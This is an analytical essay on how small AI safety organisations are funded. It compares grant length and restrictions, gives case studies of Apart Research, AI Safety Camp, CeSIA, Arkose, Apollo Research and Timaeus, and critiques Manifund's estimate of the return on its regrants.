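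In a second experiment, the professors would give up only about $50,000 of a grant averaging $780,000 to have an extra year to spend it. But the grants were hypothetical, just 3 per cent of professors completed the survey, and those who did had other security, with grants providing about 16 per cent of their pay on average. Another year of funding is worth much more to someone whose whole salary depends on a grant. Still, the result for professors without tenure suggests that longer grants may not make small groups bolder, because people with insecure jobs may go on choosing safe projects even when the grant lasts an extra year.

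### What a project grant leaves unpaid

How long a grant lasts and whether it is restricted are separate choices. A funder can give general support for six months or a project grant for three years. A restriction can shorten a group's runway even when the grant is long.

Suppose the invented group has €180,000 in the bank and spends €30,000 a month. Its runway is in practice three months, rather than the six those figures suggest, because €150,000 of the money is a project grant that pays €20,000 a month for two researchers and their computing. The director, the rent and the accountant cost another €10,000 a month, and the group has only €30,000 of general support to pay for them. That money runs out after three months, while €90,000 of project money is still in the bank.

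Nonprofit Quarterly's *Is Diversification of Revenue Good for Nonprofit Financial Health* describes the same problem in ordinary charities, where a government grant may pay less than the full cost of a service and the charity covers the rest from its unrestricted money. The article doesn't measure how often this happens. A funder can avoid the shortfall by including a fair share of core costs in the project budget, which in the example means paying €30,000 a month instead of €20,000. The group could then keep going until the project ended, but it still couldn't change its plans or build a reserve without permission.

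Some grant restrictions matter less in practice than on paper. In 1980 the geneticist Mario Capecchi asked the NIH to fund three projects. The reviewers liked two and advised him to drop the third, a method for altering chosen genes in mammalian cells. Azoulay and colleagues recount that he took the grant and put almost all his effort into the third project. It worked within four years, and he later shared a Nobel Prize for it. By his own account, failure would have ended his NIH funding. Nobody collects the stories of researchers who ignored the reviewers and found nothing, but his case does show that a strictly enforced project grant can prevent important work.

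A restriction on how a grant is spent also affects a small group more than a large one. A large institute that was going to do the project anyway can pay for it with the grant and spend its own money on something else. A four-person group with a single grant has no other money, so it has to do the work the grant was made for.

Project grants still have good uses. One of the grants on Habryka's list paid Daniel Filan $23,544 to make 12 more episodes of his podcast on AI safety research, which didn't require general support. A donor who admires CeSIA's technical work but sees no point in coaching YouTubers can fund only the technical work, and may give nothing if general support is the only option. General support makes most sense when the funder trusts the people to choose their own work, or when the organisation does only one thing.

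### What funders get from short grants

A funder who gives an untested team one year of funding instead of two can stop after the first if the work is poor. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a funder backs ten new teams at €360,000 a year each, and that five of them are good. Two-year grants for all ten cost €7.2 million and pay for ten years of good work, or €720,000 for each good year. If the funder gives all ten teams one year and renews five, it spends €5.4 million, and the amount of good work it gets depends on how well it picks the five.

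| Share of renewals that go to good teams | Years of good work | Cost of each good year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 per cent | 10 | €540,000 |
| 70 per cent | 8.5 | €635,000 |
| 50 per cent (no better than chance) | 7.5 | €720,000 |

Short grants make good work a quarter cheaper if the funder's judgement is perfect, but save nothing if it is no better than chance. If the funder judges correctly 70 per cent of the time, the saving disappears once applications, uncertainty and departures reduce the good teams' output by 12 per cent, or about six weeks' work a year. The funder's staff also have to make ten extra decisions after the first year.

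The case for short grants is strong when early results are informative, as they usually are for a course or a hackathon. It is weaker for slow research, where a renewal decision after a few months is closer to a guess, and when the funder already knows the founders well and so learns less from the first year.

Short grants also let a funder try more teams. With €3.6 million, it can pay for ten teams for one year or five for two. This is a good use of money when nobody can predict which founders will succeed, and BlueDot's short Seed Grants suit this purpose. Myers and Tham's survey of professors offers some support. Those offered smaller grants were slightly more likely to say they would explore new directions, while larger grants made them more likely to expand existing projects. But a professor can add a small grant to an existing laboratory, whereas a new group may have to pay for everything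 out of its first grant, so a small one may not be enough to test its idea properly.

Another reason for funders to avoid long commitments is that AI changes quickly. A funder who has promised all its money for three years can't move it when a new problem becomes urgent. But rapid change also favours general support. By the end of a one-year project grant, the invented group is following a plan it submitted 16 months earlier, whereas a group with general support can change its plans in a week. Whether the funder or the group should have that freedom depends on which is likely to notice a change first. A funder who reads hundreds of proposals may see that a subject has become crowded, while a team that tests AI models every week will probably be the first to know that its test has become too easy.

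HHMI kept its freedom to end funding without forcing laboratories to close abruptly. It ended 15.5 per cent of appointments after the first term and 28 per cent of the remainder after the second, and its two years of closing money gave people time to find other funders. A small group could manage with less, but even six months would cost €180,000 for the invented group, half as much as its first grant, and the money would go to teams that the funder had decided not to renew. A funder who supports many untested teams may reasonably prefer to spend it on new ones, though two or three months of closing money would at least cover the notice period.

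### Would more funders help?

Finding more sources of money could keep one late decision from closing a group, but research on other nonprofits gives this approach only modest support. Hung and Hager (2018) combined 296 results from 40 studies and found a small but statistically significant association between more varied income and better financial health, though the direction of the association varied between studies. In Nonprofit Quarterly, they concluded that the arguments for and against diversifying income were about even, because each new source requires its own applications, reports and expertise.

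More varied income seems to harm the financial health of some kinds of nonprofit. *Revenue composition and financial health of nonprofit humanitarian and emergency health services* found this in the tax filings of 11,335 organisations from 2003 to 2020. The effect also depends on which source of income replaces which. According to *The Impact of Revenue Diversification on Expected Revenue*, nonprofits that replace some of their earned income with donations can expect steadier but lower income. If they replace investment income with donations instead, they can expect steadier and higher income.

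Most of this research concerns organisations that can choose between fees, investments, government contracts and gifts. Most small AI safety groups lack that choice, so they usually diversify by adding another grant, and the new funder may be spending the same donor's money. In 2022, for example, a group with grants from Open Philanthropy and the LTFF had two sets of decision-makers, which was useful if one said no, but Open Philanthropy supplied about 45 per cent of the LTFF's money.

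The NIH study's results were more encouraging for laboratories with more than one R01. In these 1,200 laboratories, which employed about 13,500 people, a gap in one grant had no measurable effect on anyone's employment or earnings. They were about twice the size of laboratories with one R01 and had more than twice as much NIH money, which may explain part of the difference. To be safe from a late renewal, they needed another grant that was still running and could pay the same people, but it could come from the same funder, as all their R01s did.

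The invented group could copy this with two one-year grants of €180,000 that start six months apart. When the first grant ends, the second still has €90,000 left. If the funder lets the group spend that money faster than planned, it can pay all four people for three months, so it could keep paying everyone if a renewal came two months late. But if the second grant pays only for two named researchers, the director and the fourth member of staff go unpaid until the renewal arrives. The director also has to write two renewal applications a year instead of one.

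## What happened to European groups whose funding ran out?

Apart Research faced a funding crisis in 2025 even though it had several funders. Apart began in Copenhagen, and its staff work remotely. It runs weekend hackathons for people who want to try AI safety research, then helps the most promising teams turn their ideas into published papers. Over the previous twelve months, it had raised about $680,000 from SFF, AISTOF and Open Philanthropy, and before that it had received grants from the LTFF and others. The money would last until June, and three weeks before the end of that month Apart was asking the public for $954,800.

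### Apart's appeal

The sum would fund Apart Research for a full year, at an expected cost of just under $80,000 a month. Apart budgeted $691,200 for eight full-time staff, or $86,400 each, and $156,000 for programmes, about two-thirds of it for travel. The remaining $107,600 was for software, office costs and fees, including $47,600 for its fiscal sponsor, Ashgro. Ashgro's fee was about 5 per cent of the whole budget, which is at the low end of the usual range.

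It also set out what smaller amounts would buy.

| Amount | What Apart promised | Months of the full budget |
|---|---|---|
| $120,000 | a continued presence in the field and work on research tools, with cuts to staff and all programmes | 1.5 |
| $238,700 | research and events for three months | 3 |
| $477,400 | research and events until the end of 2025 | 6 |
| $954,800 | research and events into 2026 | 12 |

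The first ten donors to Apart's campaign offered $346 between them, far short of the $10,000 Manifund required before it would pay anything out. Then Richard Ngo, a regrantor and former OpenAI researcher, gave $100,000. Manifund's dashboard lists only two other grants from him in that fifteen-month cycle, for $15,000 and $5,000. Three other regrantors also contributed: Ryan Kidd gave $10,000, Gavin Leech $5,000 and the forecaster Nuño Sempere $50. Together, the four regrantors covered about six weeks of Apart's budget.

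Other donors brought the total on Manifund to about $135,000. The whole campaign closed in July with a reported $619,921, most of it from outside Manifund. The campaign reached 65 per cent of its goal, enough to run the planned programme for nearly eight months.

A public deadline can end what Habryka called donor-chicken, in which each donor waits in the hope that someone else will pay. When a group says it will run out of money in three weeks, donors have to decide quickly whether to risk that no one else will. But employees and job applicants read the same announcement, and a group that made one every year could hardly expect good people to stay.

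### Why the money ran out

In *Why is Apart Research suddenly in dire need of funding*, a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, a past donor asked whether a major funder had suddenly dropped the group, why it had no cash reserve, and whether it had hired eight people too quickly. The donor had taken part in a hackathon and given Apart about $300 the previous December.

Apart said that Open Philanthropy had not withdrawn any funding, but that the LTFF had turned down its application. It said it had felt confident about the application because it had done better than expected with its previous LTFF grant. According to Apart, the grantmaker handling the application rated it second among all those they had considered, and the fund rejected it only because it could not afford a grant of that size.

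The LTFF's finances make this plausible. It gave $1.2 million in all of 2025, and Apart's budget for one year would have taken four-fifths of that. But the fund's managers had been warning of a shortage since 2023, and Apart conceded that it should have tracked its funders' finances more closely.

Open Philanthropy had contributed less than Apart hoped. Apart complained that Open Philanthropy's staff had not examined its work in much depth, and that it tended to hear their doubts only after a decision, too late to answer them. Two of the earlier grants, which Open Philanthropy lists together at $130,050, paid for four hackathons, or about $32,500 per event. Because these were project grants, they did little for a team that also had to run a fellowship all year.

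Much of Apart's other income had the same limitation. In the forum thread, it said that money for specific research projects was fairly easy to find, and named OpenAI's nonprofit, Schmidt Sciences, the Foresight Institute and private companies as possible sources. Finding and training new researchers around the world was harder to fund, and for that Apart depended mostly on Open Philanthropy, the LTFF and SFF. It also had dozens of sponsors and research partners, but donated computing time for hackathon teams does not pay the people who supervise their papers.

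Apart had also grown on the assumption that its income would keep rising. Its funding had increased in both 2023 and 2024, and it expected donors to give more as AI became more capable. Its 2025 budget was 40 per cent higher than the amount it had raised in 2024, but the field's largest expansion did not come until 2026. Apart later thought it might have done better to stay at its mid-2024 size for longer. If it had limited its spending to $680,000 a year, the money from the campaign would have lasted eleven months instead of eight.

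The reply included no figure for reserves. Three months of the new budget would have come to about $240,000, more than a third of what Apart had raised in a year. To save that much, Apart would have needed a smaller team or a funder willing to let it keep a large sum unspent. The donor was right to ask about hiring, but a group can't build reserves from grants that cover only its planned costs.

Apart also said in its reply that it wished it had spent more time with funders in San Francisco and London. It would have included more stories from participants in its applications, because these impressed donors more than it had expected. It also wanted to find wealthy supporters outside AI safety, though it thought that would take about two years.

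Apart considered the late start of its campaign a minor mistake, but it seems more serious than that. If Apart had started with three months' money in hand, it could have responded to a weak first week by cutting costs gradually. With only three weeks left, a weak first week threatened everyone's job. However, Apart had been waiting for funders to answer, and a public appeal in March might have seemed premature while it still expected a grant from the LTFF.

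### A smaller Apart

Apart Research's leadership changed at about the same time. Co-founder Esben Kran was building Seldon, an AI security company that Apart called its for-profit sister organisation. In an undated reply to Austin Chen on Manifund, Apart said that Kran had become chairman of the board and would act as chief executive until it found a replacement. It was also reorganising its programmes and academic work.

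By November 2025, Apart Research was fundraising again, with about half as many staff as its earlier budget had included. The table gives a rough comparison of its two appeals. The Studio is a short programme in which hackathon teams develop a research proposal. Fellows then spend several months turning a proposal into a paper.

| | Mid-2025 appeal | November 2025 appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Full-time staff | 8 in the budget | about 4 |
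| Hackathon participants since the start | more than 3,500 | more than 5,000 |
| People supported in the Studio since December 2024 | 40 | 45 |
| Fellows since the start | 105 | 105 |
| Job placements since the start | 26 | 30 |

Apart's hackathons were doing well. It had run five since June, and the largest, with BlueDot Impact, attracted more than 1,000 participants and 15 local groups. But the Studio seems to have almost stopped. It had supported 40 people in about its first six months and only five more by November. Apart may not have updated every total, so the unchanged number of fellows could be out of date. Still, Apart said it was working at capacity and could not support all the qualified applicants.

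A remote hackathon can take hundreds more people without many more staff, but each research team needs someone to read drafts and discuss experiments. Apart could therefore attract more newcomers than before but help fewer of them with the long research stage after the hackathon, and a funder who looked only at attendance would have missed most of the damage.

It is unclear whether Apart cut jobs to save money or people left while their future was uncertain. Halving its costs would have made the $619,921 last almost 16 months, into the autumn of 2026. Apart would have needed new money to rebuild the team. It wanted about $90,000 for another research project manager, $100,000 for an engineer and $80,000 for communications work.

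Apart was still operating in 2026. Foresight Institute's *Jaime Raldua Veuthey* names Apart's former research engineer as its chief executive and describes a new fellowship in San Francisco and Berlin. Fellows work full time and in person for six to eight weeks, with mentors available remotely. In 2025 Apart had told donors that remote, part-time study was essential for people in the middle of another career, so the fellowship is a large change, at least for this part of its work. It is uncertain whether Apart has returned to its former size.

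### AI Safety Camp

AI Safety Camp ran short of money because another organisation went bankrupt. The camp arranges online research projects for small teams, whose members can take part while studying or working. It has no office and counts as European mainly because of its organisers, one of whom, Remmelt Ellen, co-founded the Dutch effective altruism association. By early 2024, the camp had completed eight editions with 251 participants.

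Some of the camp's grants had come from FTX money. After FTX collapsed, the camp froze $255,000 in case the bankruptcy estate demanded repayment. The camp budgeted $7,000 a month for each organiser, or $252,000 a year for its three staff, so the frozen money was about equal to a year's payroll.

The operations coordinator had to leave in 2023. Ellen and his fellow organiser Linda Linsefors ran the ninth camp, for about 150 people, as volunteers. They still had $99,000 from SFF, but it was for participants' stipends, so they could not pay themselves from it.

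Ellen and Linsefors asked the public to fund a tenth camp and described two versions. The cheap one would cost $58,000, enough for two organisers for four months and some software. It included no stipends and no continuous support for teams once their projects had begun. The normal version would cost $313,000, enough for three organisers for six months and stipends for about 160 people. Donations just about covered the cheap version. The organisers received no pay for the ninth camp, although they thought back pay would be reasonable because they had been living on their savings.

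Besides the threat of repayment, the camp had few funders to approach, and the same evaluator had considered it for two of them, SFF and the LTFF. He told the organisers that he had been too busy, but guessed that he was not very interested in most of their projects or in their work on restricting AI development. His hurried opinion therefore affected the camp's chances with both funders.

The organisers had not made a full application to Open Philanthropy, because they thought the camp did not fit its programmes. They had sent only a short request in early 2023 for money to replace the FTX funds, and Open Philanthropy refused it. Ellen had also criticised Open Philanthropy in public for supporting AI companies. He stood by the criticism but suspected that its tone had not helped. By the time the cheap version of the camp was secure, Linsefors was preparing an application to one of Open Philanthropy's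 open calls.

### CeSIA's appeals

CeSIA in Paris never ran out of money entirely, though it repeatedly failed to raise much from the public on Manifund. In 2024, it presented a first-year budget of $338,000 and had already raised $150,000 of it. Neel Nanda asked whether such a new organisation would spread itself too thin by combining advocacy, research and training. CeSIA answered that the activities supported one another and that more than 15 volunteers were helping.

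Another reader wanted to give but complained that the appeal had a high minimum, a short deadline and very little visibility. A CeSIA founder sent him to the donation page of EffiSciences, CeSIA's parent association. CeSIA later launched with eleven people, so it must have found most of its money elsewhere.

The next appeal, CeSIA's *Scaling AI safety awareness via content creators*, was much smaller. It asked for $36,000 to employ someone for six months to advise YouTubers and other creators, or $18,000 for three months. CeSIA expected to pay about one cent per view, compared with the four cents it estimated for Open Philanthropy's support of the science channel Kurzgesagt. Readers praised the idea, but the appeal closed with nothing raised. Afterwards a donor, Anton Makiievskyi, offered to fund it if CeSIA reopened the application.

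His offer shows how much can depend on the right person seeing a proposal in time, but those who passed were not necessarily wrong. CeSIA had advised on two videos, one with more than four million views and the other with 25,000, so it was hard to predict what the next one would achieve.

CeSIA sought at least $150,000, and ideally $400,000, for *From Nobel Signatures to Binding Red Lines*, a project to find a government that would champion international limits on dangerous uses and abilities of AI, and to help AI companies agree on common safety thresholds. CeSIA had already helped lead a call for such limits, which 12 Nobel laureates and 10 former heads of state signed. Thirty days before the deadline of 3 January 2026, the project had no funding offers.

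Neither project appears on the list of regrants through June 2026. Without a regrantor, the diplomatic campaign probably had little chance of reaching $150,000 on the site. Its plan also included advice from professional lobbyists at the United Nations, which may have been a poor fit for a platform that normally asks recipients not to try to influence legislation.

The minimum each project had to raise before receiving any money may also have mattered. Apart's was about 1 per cent of its goal, so someone who gave $50 could reasonably expect Apart to receive it. CeSIA set minimums of 50 per cent for the YouTube project and 38 per cent for the diplomatic one. It had a legitimate reason, since it could not hire an adviser with a tenth of a salary, but small donors had little reason to give first. CeSIA did better when a single regrantor was interested in a defined piece of work. Kidd, for example,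 paid for most of its textbook.

CeSIA could survive these failures because it had other funders and did not need Manifund for its core salaries. In December 2025 it still had an executive director, an operations chief and heads of public affairs and editorial work. It described the $150,000 as money to act quickly while it finalised institutional funding. Apart, by contrast, would have had to cut staff and programmes immediately if its June 2025 appeal had failed.

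### Arkose and the closures that are hard to see

Arkose, an American group with a similar purpose, did close. It approached experienced machine-learning professionals and advised them individually on how to move into AI safety. Between December 2023 and June 2025, its staff held calls with 311 people. It then shut down for lack of money, after applying over the previous year to all the major funders of field-building and several minor ones.

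Only 52 per cent of these professionals gave feedback on their first call. Arkose reported that 78 per cent of those who did said the call had accelerated their involvement in the field, which is about 40 per cent of the people it had called. They answered immediately after the conversation, too early to know whether they would change jobs. Funders had reason to want more evidence, but Arkose said that they gave it little feedback and often none. Its staff decided to close the organisation rather than guess what funders wanted and redesign the work to match.

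Apart had an advantage when it appealed to the public because thousands of people had attended its hackathons, and many could say in a sentence how they had benefited. Private conversations with a senior engineer may be just as useful, but far fewer people would notice if that service disappeared.

Apart, AI Safety Camp and CeSIA all survived their funding troubles in some form, but these three cases are a poor guide to how often European groups close. A group that makes a public appeal already has some supporters and someone with time to write it. Volunteers in a smaller country may stop meeting when their organiser takes a full-time job, and their website may stay online for years. Even Apart's loss of staff is easy to miss, because the figure of about four is in a note near the end of a long fundraising post.

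### Were the refusals mistakes?

Apart, AI Safety Camp and Arkose were all trying to pay people to do field-building. Training groups have better access to Coefficient Giving than European research or policy groups do, but the money is spread unevenly among them. BlueDot received $25.6 million in the year that Apart nearly ran out of money. When Leech explained his grant to Apart, he compared Apart with BlueDot and three other groups that introduce people to AI safety, and noted that three of the four also had trouble getting money from institutions. A research group that Coefficient rejects may still find someone to pay for a particular paper, but a training group has fewer other funders to ask for its managers' salaries.

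Slow or uninformative answers from funders made matters worse for AI Safety Camp, Apart and Arkose, but their troubles otherwise had different causes. AI Safety Camp would have had a year's payroll if FTX had not failed. Apart might have avoided a public campaign by growing more slowly. Arkose never found a major funder willing to keep it going.

Funders may have had good reasons for some of the refusals. In the thread about Apart, one commenter wondered whether the group had suffered the same fate as the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), an American advocacy organisation that appeared to have run out of money. The commenter had heard, but not confirmed, that Open Philanthropy had withdrawn and other funders had followed. Another commenter disagreed, saying that several funders who were happy to defy Open Philanthropy had considered CAIP and rejected it for their own reasons.

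If the second commenter was right, several people had examined CAIP separately and reached the same conclusion, so the refusals were fairly strong evidence against it. Had the funders copied one another, the later refusals would have added no evidence to the first. An outsider could not tell which had happened from the list of rejections alone.

A careful funder could find reasons to doubt the European groups too. AI Safety Camp had accepted two-thirds of the proposed projects on restricting AI and four-fifths of the rest, and its organisers admitted that, as volunteers, they had settled for a less thorough selection. Nanda's worry about CeSIA's many activities was reasonable, and Apart wanted a much larger budget before securing the income to support it.

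Apart argued that funders in AI safety take rejections too seriously. It cited the investors who turned down Airbnb and Amazon, and Katalin Karikó, who struggled for years to get grants for the research that later made mRNA vaccines possible. These examples prove only that good ideas sometimes get rejected, since few people remember the rejected companies that would have failed anyway.

The LTFF's decision is a better argument for Apart. If the fund really rated the application so highly and lacked only the money, its refusal is not evidence against the work. The evaluator's hasty guess about AI Safety Camp is also weak evidence, especially since both co-founders of Apollo Research had attended the camp. Funders who later hear that the LTFF or SFF turned a group down need to know whether the reason was the group itself, the evaluator's workload or a lack of money.

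A correct refusal can also do unnecessary harm if it comes late or without a reason. Arkose spent a year applying while its money ran down. After the first application, a funder who doubted its survey could have asked for evidence of career changes, which would have given the staff several months to collect it or look for other jobs. Grantmakers with hundreds of applications cannot explain every decision in detail, and some applicants will dispute any reason they get, but grantmakers can tell a group in one sentence whether to apply again. A team with four months of money left may find a clear no more useful than a vague expression of interest.

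## Which early grants led to lasting organisations?

Arkose closed and Apart shrank, while other groups that began around the same time grew several times over. Looking only at the groups that people still talk about would make early grants seem more successful than they were. A better starting point is a list published before the outcomes were known, such as the Survival and Flourishing Fund's table of awards for the second half of 2023, which includes the Lightspeed awards.

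### Twelve groups from 2023

The table below follows twelve European groups from that list. The award column totals what each group was due from both rounds, including speculation grants. "Unknown" means the group's current status is unconfirmed, and it may well be thriving.

| Group | Base | 2023 award | Other known grants | Latest confirmed state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre for Long-Term Resilience | London | $1,572,500 | at least £4M from Open Philanthropy; up to $565,000 from SFF in 2025 | operating in 2025 |
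| Apollo Research | London | $882,500 | $3.7M from Open Philanthropy; about $335,000 in regrants | grown, about 40 staff in 2026 |
| SaferAI | Paris | $325,800 | $100,000 regrant and up to $311,000 from SFF in 2025 | 14 staff in 2025 |
| MATS London | London | $282,300 | not known | unknown |
| ACS | Prague | $243,500 | up to $706,000 from SFF in 2025 | 5 staff in 2025 |
| Epistea | Prague | $229,000 | not known | unknown |
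| PIBBSS | paid through Prague | $186,000 | not known | unknown |
| ENAIS | across Europe | $55,000 | not known | unknown |
| Catalyze Impact | ran a programme in London | $30,000 | $74,000 from SFF in 2025 | operating in 2025 |
| PauseAI | Utrecht | $20,000 | not known | 20 staff in 2025 |
| EffiSciences | France | $10,000 | not known | unknown, but its offshoot CeSIA was operating in December 2025 |
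| AI Safety Aachen | Aachen | $3,000 | not known | unknown |

Six of the twelve organisations were active in 2025 or later, and none is known to have closed, so between half and all of the cohort survived for about two years. Only Apollo's status is confirmed for late 2026, so a survival rate for the full three years can't be calculated.

Even if a complete count showed that all twelve groups had survived, their risk of closing could still have been fairly high. If each had a one-in-five chance of closing, all twelve would survive about 7 per cent of the time. With a one-in-ten chance, they would all survive 28 per cent of the time. The twelve are also not fully independent, because ACS and PIBBSS received their money through Epistea, so trouble there could have hurt all three.

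The cohort also leaves out some European recipients, such as GovAI, AI Forensics and the Wytham Abbey conference venue, but most of the omissions are individuals. Someone who received $40,000 to try an idea and gave up after six months would not appear in a list of named groups, so the list undercounts early failures.

The size of the award is a poor guide to how large an organisation became. PauseAI was to receive $20,000 and had 20 staff two years later, while ACS was to receive $243,500 and had five. EffiSciences was to receive $10,000, and its offshoot CeSIA launched the next year with eleven people. Other donors must have paid for most of that growth. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience and Apollo accounted for 64 per cent of the cohort's money, and both had large grants from elsewhere. Open Philanthropy gave the centre £4 million in general support over three years and offered to match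 up to £3 million from other donors, so the centre's survival would be weak evidence that the 2023 award made a difference.

### Apollo Research

Apollo Research has the best-documented history of the twelve. It launched in May 2023 with eight people, and Rethink Priorities, an American research charity, acted as its fiscal sponsor. Apollo reported in its launch announcement that it had enough money to begin but was $1.4 million short for its first year. It thought it could use another $4 million to $6 million, and within days increased that estimate to between $7 million and $10 million because its hiring plans had changed.

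Apollo Research received its first large grant in June. Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research — Startup Funding* (2023) gives the amount as $1,535,480. SFF's speculators provided another $490,000, and smaller donors gave less than $200,000. This money would pay the existing team for about a year. Apollo's *Hire 3 additional AI safety research engineers / scientists*, a Manifund proposal from that summer, requested about $600,000 to employ three more people. Each would cost $150,000 to $250,000 a year, including a London salary, a visa and computing. Apollo said that having more than ten months of funding would make it easier to plan and to recruit experienced people.

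Tristan Hume gave Apollo $200,000 and Evan Hubinger gave $100,000. Hume thought that a London lab could hire good researchers who would have trouble getting an American visa. Hubinger had mentored Apollo's co-founder Marius Hobbhahn and thought the research plan close to ideal, but he worried that Apollo might hire too fast and that a small outside group might not get access to the most advanced models. Marcus Abramovitch, who also contributed, could not understand why Open Philanthropy and SFF had not funded Apollo fully. Apollo answered that several funders had expected someone else to fill the funding gap.

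The regrants totalled about $335,000, and Apollo's Manifund account shows withdrawals of $339,409, including later donations. At $200,000 a year per researcher, the $300,000 from Hume and Hubinger paid for 18 months of one person's work, which was useful to a group with more experiments than people to run them. But Apollo already had enough money to employ its existing staff for a year, so the regrants probably helped it hire sooner and had little effect on whether it survived its first year.

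Open Philanthropy is more likely than the regrantors to have made Apollo possible. Its startup grant was more than half of the $2.75 million that Apollo is known to have raised in 2023, while the regrants were 12 per cent. Eleven months later, it recommended another grant of $2,178,700 for general support, according to Good Ventures' *Apollo Research — General Support* (2024).

The access problem Hubinger worried about turned out to be manageable. According to Apollo Research's *About Apollo*, the group tested OpenAI's o1 model before its public release in 2024, and by 2025 it was running tests for all the major AI companies. Apollo hired more slowly than it had planned. It had expected to have 15 to 30 people by June 2024 if it could raise the money, and the worldwide survey of September 2025 counted 19.

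Money remained a problem for Apollo Research throughout. In December 2024, after about $4.9 million in known grants, it was still looking for philanthropic funders who would commit seven-figure sums year after year, and fundraising took up a lot of its leaders' time (Apollo Research, 2024). It had hired five people in the previous six months, and the first-choice candidate for each role had accepted. Apollo was by then among the best-known groups in its field, but its reputation and hiring record evidently did not free it from constant fundraising.

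In January 2026, Apollo Research left its fiscal sponsor and became a public benefit corporation, a type of American company that can pursue a stated public purpose as well as profit. Apollo had mentioned this possibility at its launch, though it wrote that full funding from philanthropic or public sources would be ideal. By 2026 it thought demand for its tests was growing too fast for a nonprofit to serve. Apollo Research (2026) announced a seed round (a company's first substantial sale of shares) led by the investment firm 50Y. Macroscopic also invested. Philanthropy still funds some of Apollo's research and governance work.

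The new company had to buy the nonprofit's intellectual property at a price set by an outside valuation firm. The nonprofit is to spend its remaining funds on its original mission, such as building the field of AI testing. Apollo also reserved two board seats for directors who are independent of the company and its funders and are allowed to put the mission ahead of other considerations. The first of these directors is the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo. These arrangements address the objection that donors paid for research from which investors will now profit, but how well they work will depend on what happens when the mission conflicts with investors' interests.

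Apollo Research, based in London, now has about forty staff, an office in San Francisco and a product called Watcher, which monitors AI agents that write software. In November 2026 Apollo described a pilot with OpenAI in which six evaluators spent four months examining how OpenAI trains and tests its models and uses them internally.

Apollo is a clear case of a lasting organisation that early grants helped to start. It is a less useful model for a group of volunteers in Sofia, because it began with experienced researchers, a chief operating officer who had scaled other start-ups, and a service that AI companies turned out to want. Funders were so keen on it that the main question among Manifund's regrantors was how much to give.

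### Timaeus and the 53-fold return

Manifund calls Apollo a less exciting success than some others because Apollo had already received $2 million before the regrants. It prefers the example of Timaeus, a research group whose $143,000 in regrants it now values at $7.6 million.

The events behind that valuation are real. SFF's table lists $29,400 for Timaeus from Lightspeed and $426,000 from SFF, matching the $455,000 that Manifund reports for autumn 2023. Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* lists $1,557,000 for operating expenses, close to the smaller of two later grants that Manifund mentions. In June 2026 Resolution, first called Sequent, announced that it would bring together researchers from Timaeus and the alignment team of the British government's AI Security Institute. Four of its seven named founders came from Timaeus and three from the institute. In August, a recruitment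 notice from Resolution in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 445* confirmed that the two organisations had merged and that Resolution was approaching 30 staff.

Coefficient Giving and Resolution have both confirmed the $160 million grant. Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026) quotes Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, calling it "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet". Only $108 million is guaranteed. The other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing the research needs, according to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. The grant took six weeks from the first conversation to confirmation.

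Timaeus is at most a marginal European case. It received its early money through Ashgro, the American fiscal sponsor that Apart also used. Resolution's main office is in Berkeley, with some staff working remotely from London, Melbourne and elsewhere. The strongest European link is the founders from the British institute, who had nothing to do with the 2023 regrants. If anything, the merger moved some of London's alignment researchers into an American organisation.

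*When you donate can matter more than where* credits Timaeus with 20 per cent of Resolution's grant. It also assumes that donors buy the same fraction of Timaeus every year, as if they were buying shares. The return is the 2026 price of that fraction divided by its 2023 price, regardless of the fraction's size.

In a real company, however, each new round usually creates new shares, so an early investor who buys no more owns a smaller part of the company. If donors bought a fifth of Timaeus each year, the 2024, 2025 and 2026 rounds would each reduce earlier donors' stakes by a fifth, leaving them with 51 per cent of their original stake. The table shows how this and other changes affect the answer.

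| Version of the calculation | Return | Value of the $143,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Manifund's version | 53 times | $7.6M |
| Only the guaranteed $108M counts | 36 times | $5.2M |
| New donors take a fifth each year | 27 times | $3.9M |
| Both of these changes | 18 times | $2.6M |
| Timaeus deserves 50 per cent of the credit | 133 times | $19.1M |
| Timaeus deserves 5 per cent of the credit | 13 times | $1.9M |

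Counting only the guaranteed money, the regrants to Timaeus would just about repay Manifund's whole regranting budget of $5.2 million, and they would fall far short if new donors took a fifth each year. But Manifund's 20 per cent is cautious given the number of founders. Manifund also treats all the money from 2023 as a single round, although the regrants came before SFF's larger award. This probably understates the regrants' value, since an investor who took the earlier risk would normally have paid a lower price.

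Even with these adjustments, Manifund's calculation would still show a 53-fold return if Resolution spent the whole grant and learned nothing useful, which is the main problem. The grant has some value as evidence, because Coefficient's staff had good reason to examine such a large grant carefully. A defender could add that a company's share price is also only an opinion about its future, but a share price reflects the judgement of many buyers and sellers, while this valuation comes from a single funder and has not yet been tested against results.

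The calculation also assumes that the regrants caused everything that followed. Timaeus began as a plan for a six-month research project, and SFF's award came only a few months after the regrants. Without Manifund, the group might have started late and still ended up at Resolution. In that case, the regrants saved it a few months. Manifund thinks that is valuable in itself, because safety research may have only a short time to influence the most advanced AI. This claim is more modest than a 53-fold return, and Jesse Hoogland's account of how the regrants helped Timaeus directly supports it.

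### What a list of successes leaves out

Besides Timaeus and Apollo, Manifund lists four early successes. Becker paid Rob Long for five weeks of research, and Long later founded Eleos AI, which has raised more than $2 million. Joseph Bloom received $25,000 as an independent researcher and now leads work on model transparency at the AI Security Institute. Manifund lists him together with Neuronpedia, a set of tools for looking inside AI models, which received $2,500. ChinaTalk, a publication that covers Chinese technology, received $38,000 when it was part-time and now has five full-time staff. A student project that received $190,000 produced a widely used test of whether AI models have hazardous knowledge.

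These are impressive results for about $740,000, and several of the grants were the recipient's first outside funding. However, they come from only seven of the 201 projects that Manifund had backed through regranting. Many of the rest are too recent to judge, but at least 113 received their money before the 2025 cycle began. Manifund picked the examples by asking an AI system to rank its past grants with hindsight, then used six of the top eight. Any funder with a hundred old grants could produce a similar list, even if it had chosen grantees at random, as long as some people in the field were bound to do well. Judging a funding method only by the projects that lasted is **survivorship bias**.

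Manifund replies that a few successes can prove a programme's value when most of the benefit comes from rare hits. This is right in principle, because a single grant that produced more good than the whole programme cost would justify the programme even if a hundred others achieved nothing. But the argument then depends entirely on how much of that success the few grants caused, which is hardest to judge for these projects. A project that several experts admire is likely both to succeed and to find other funding.

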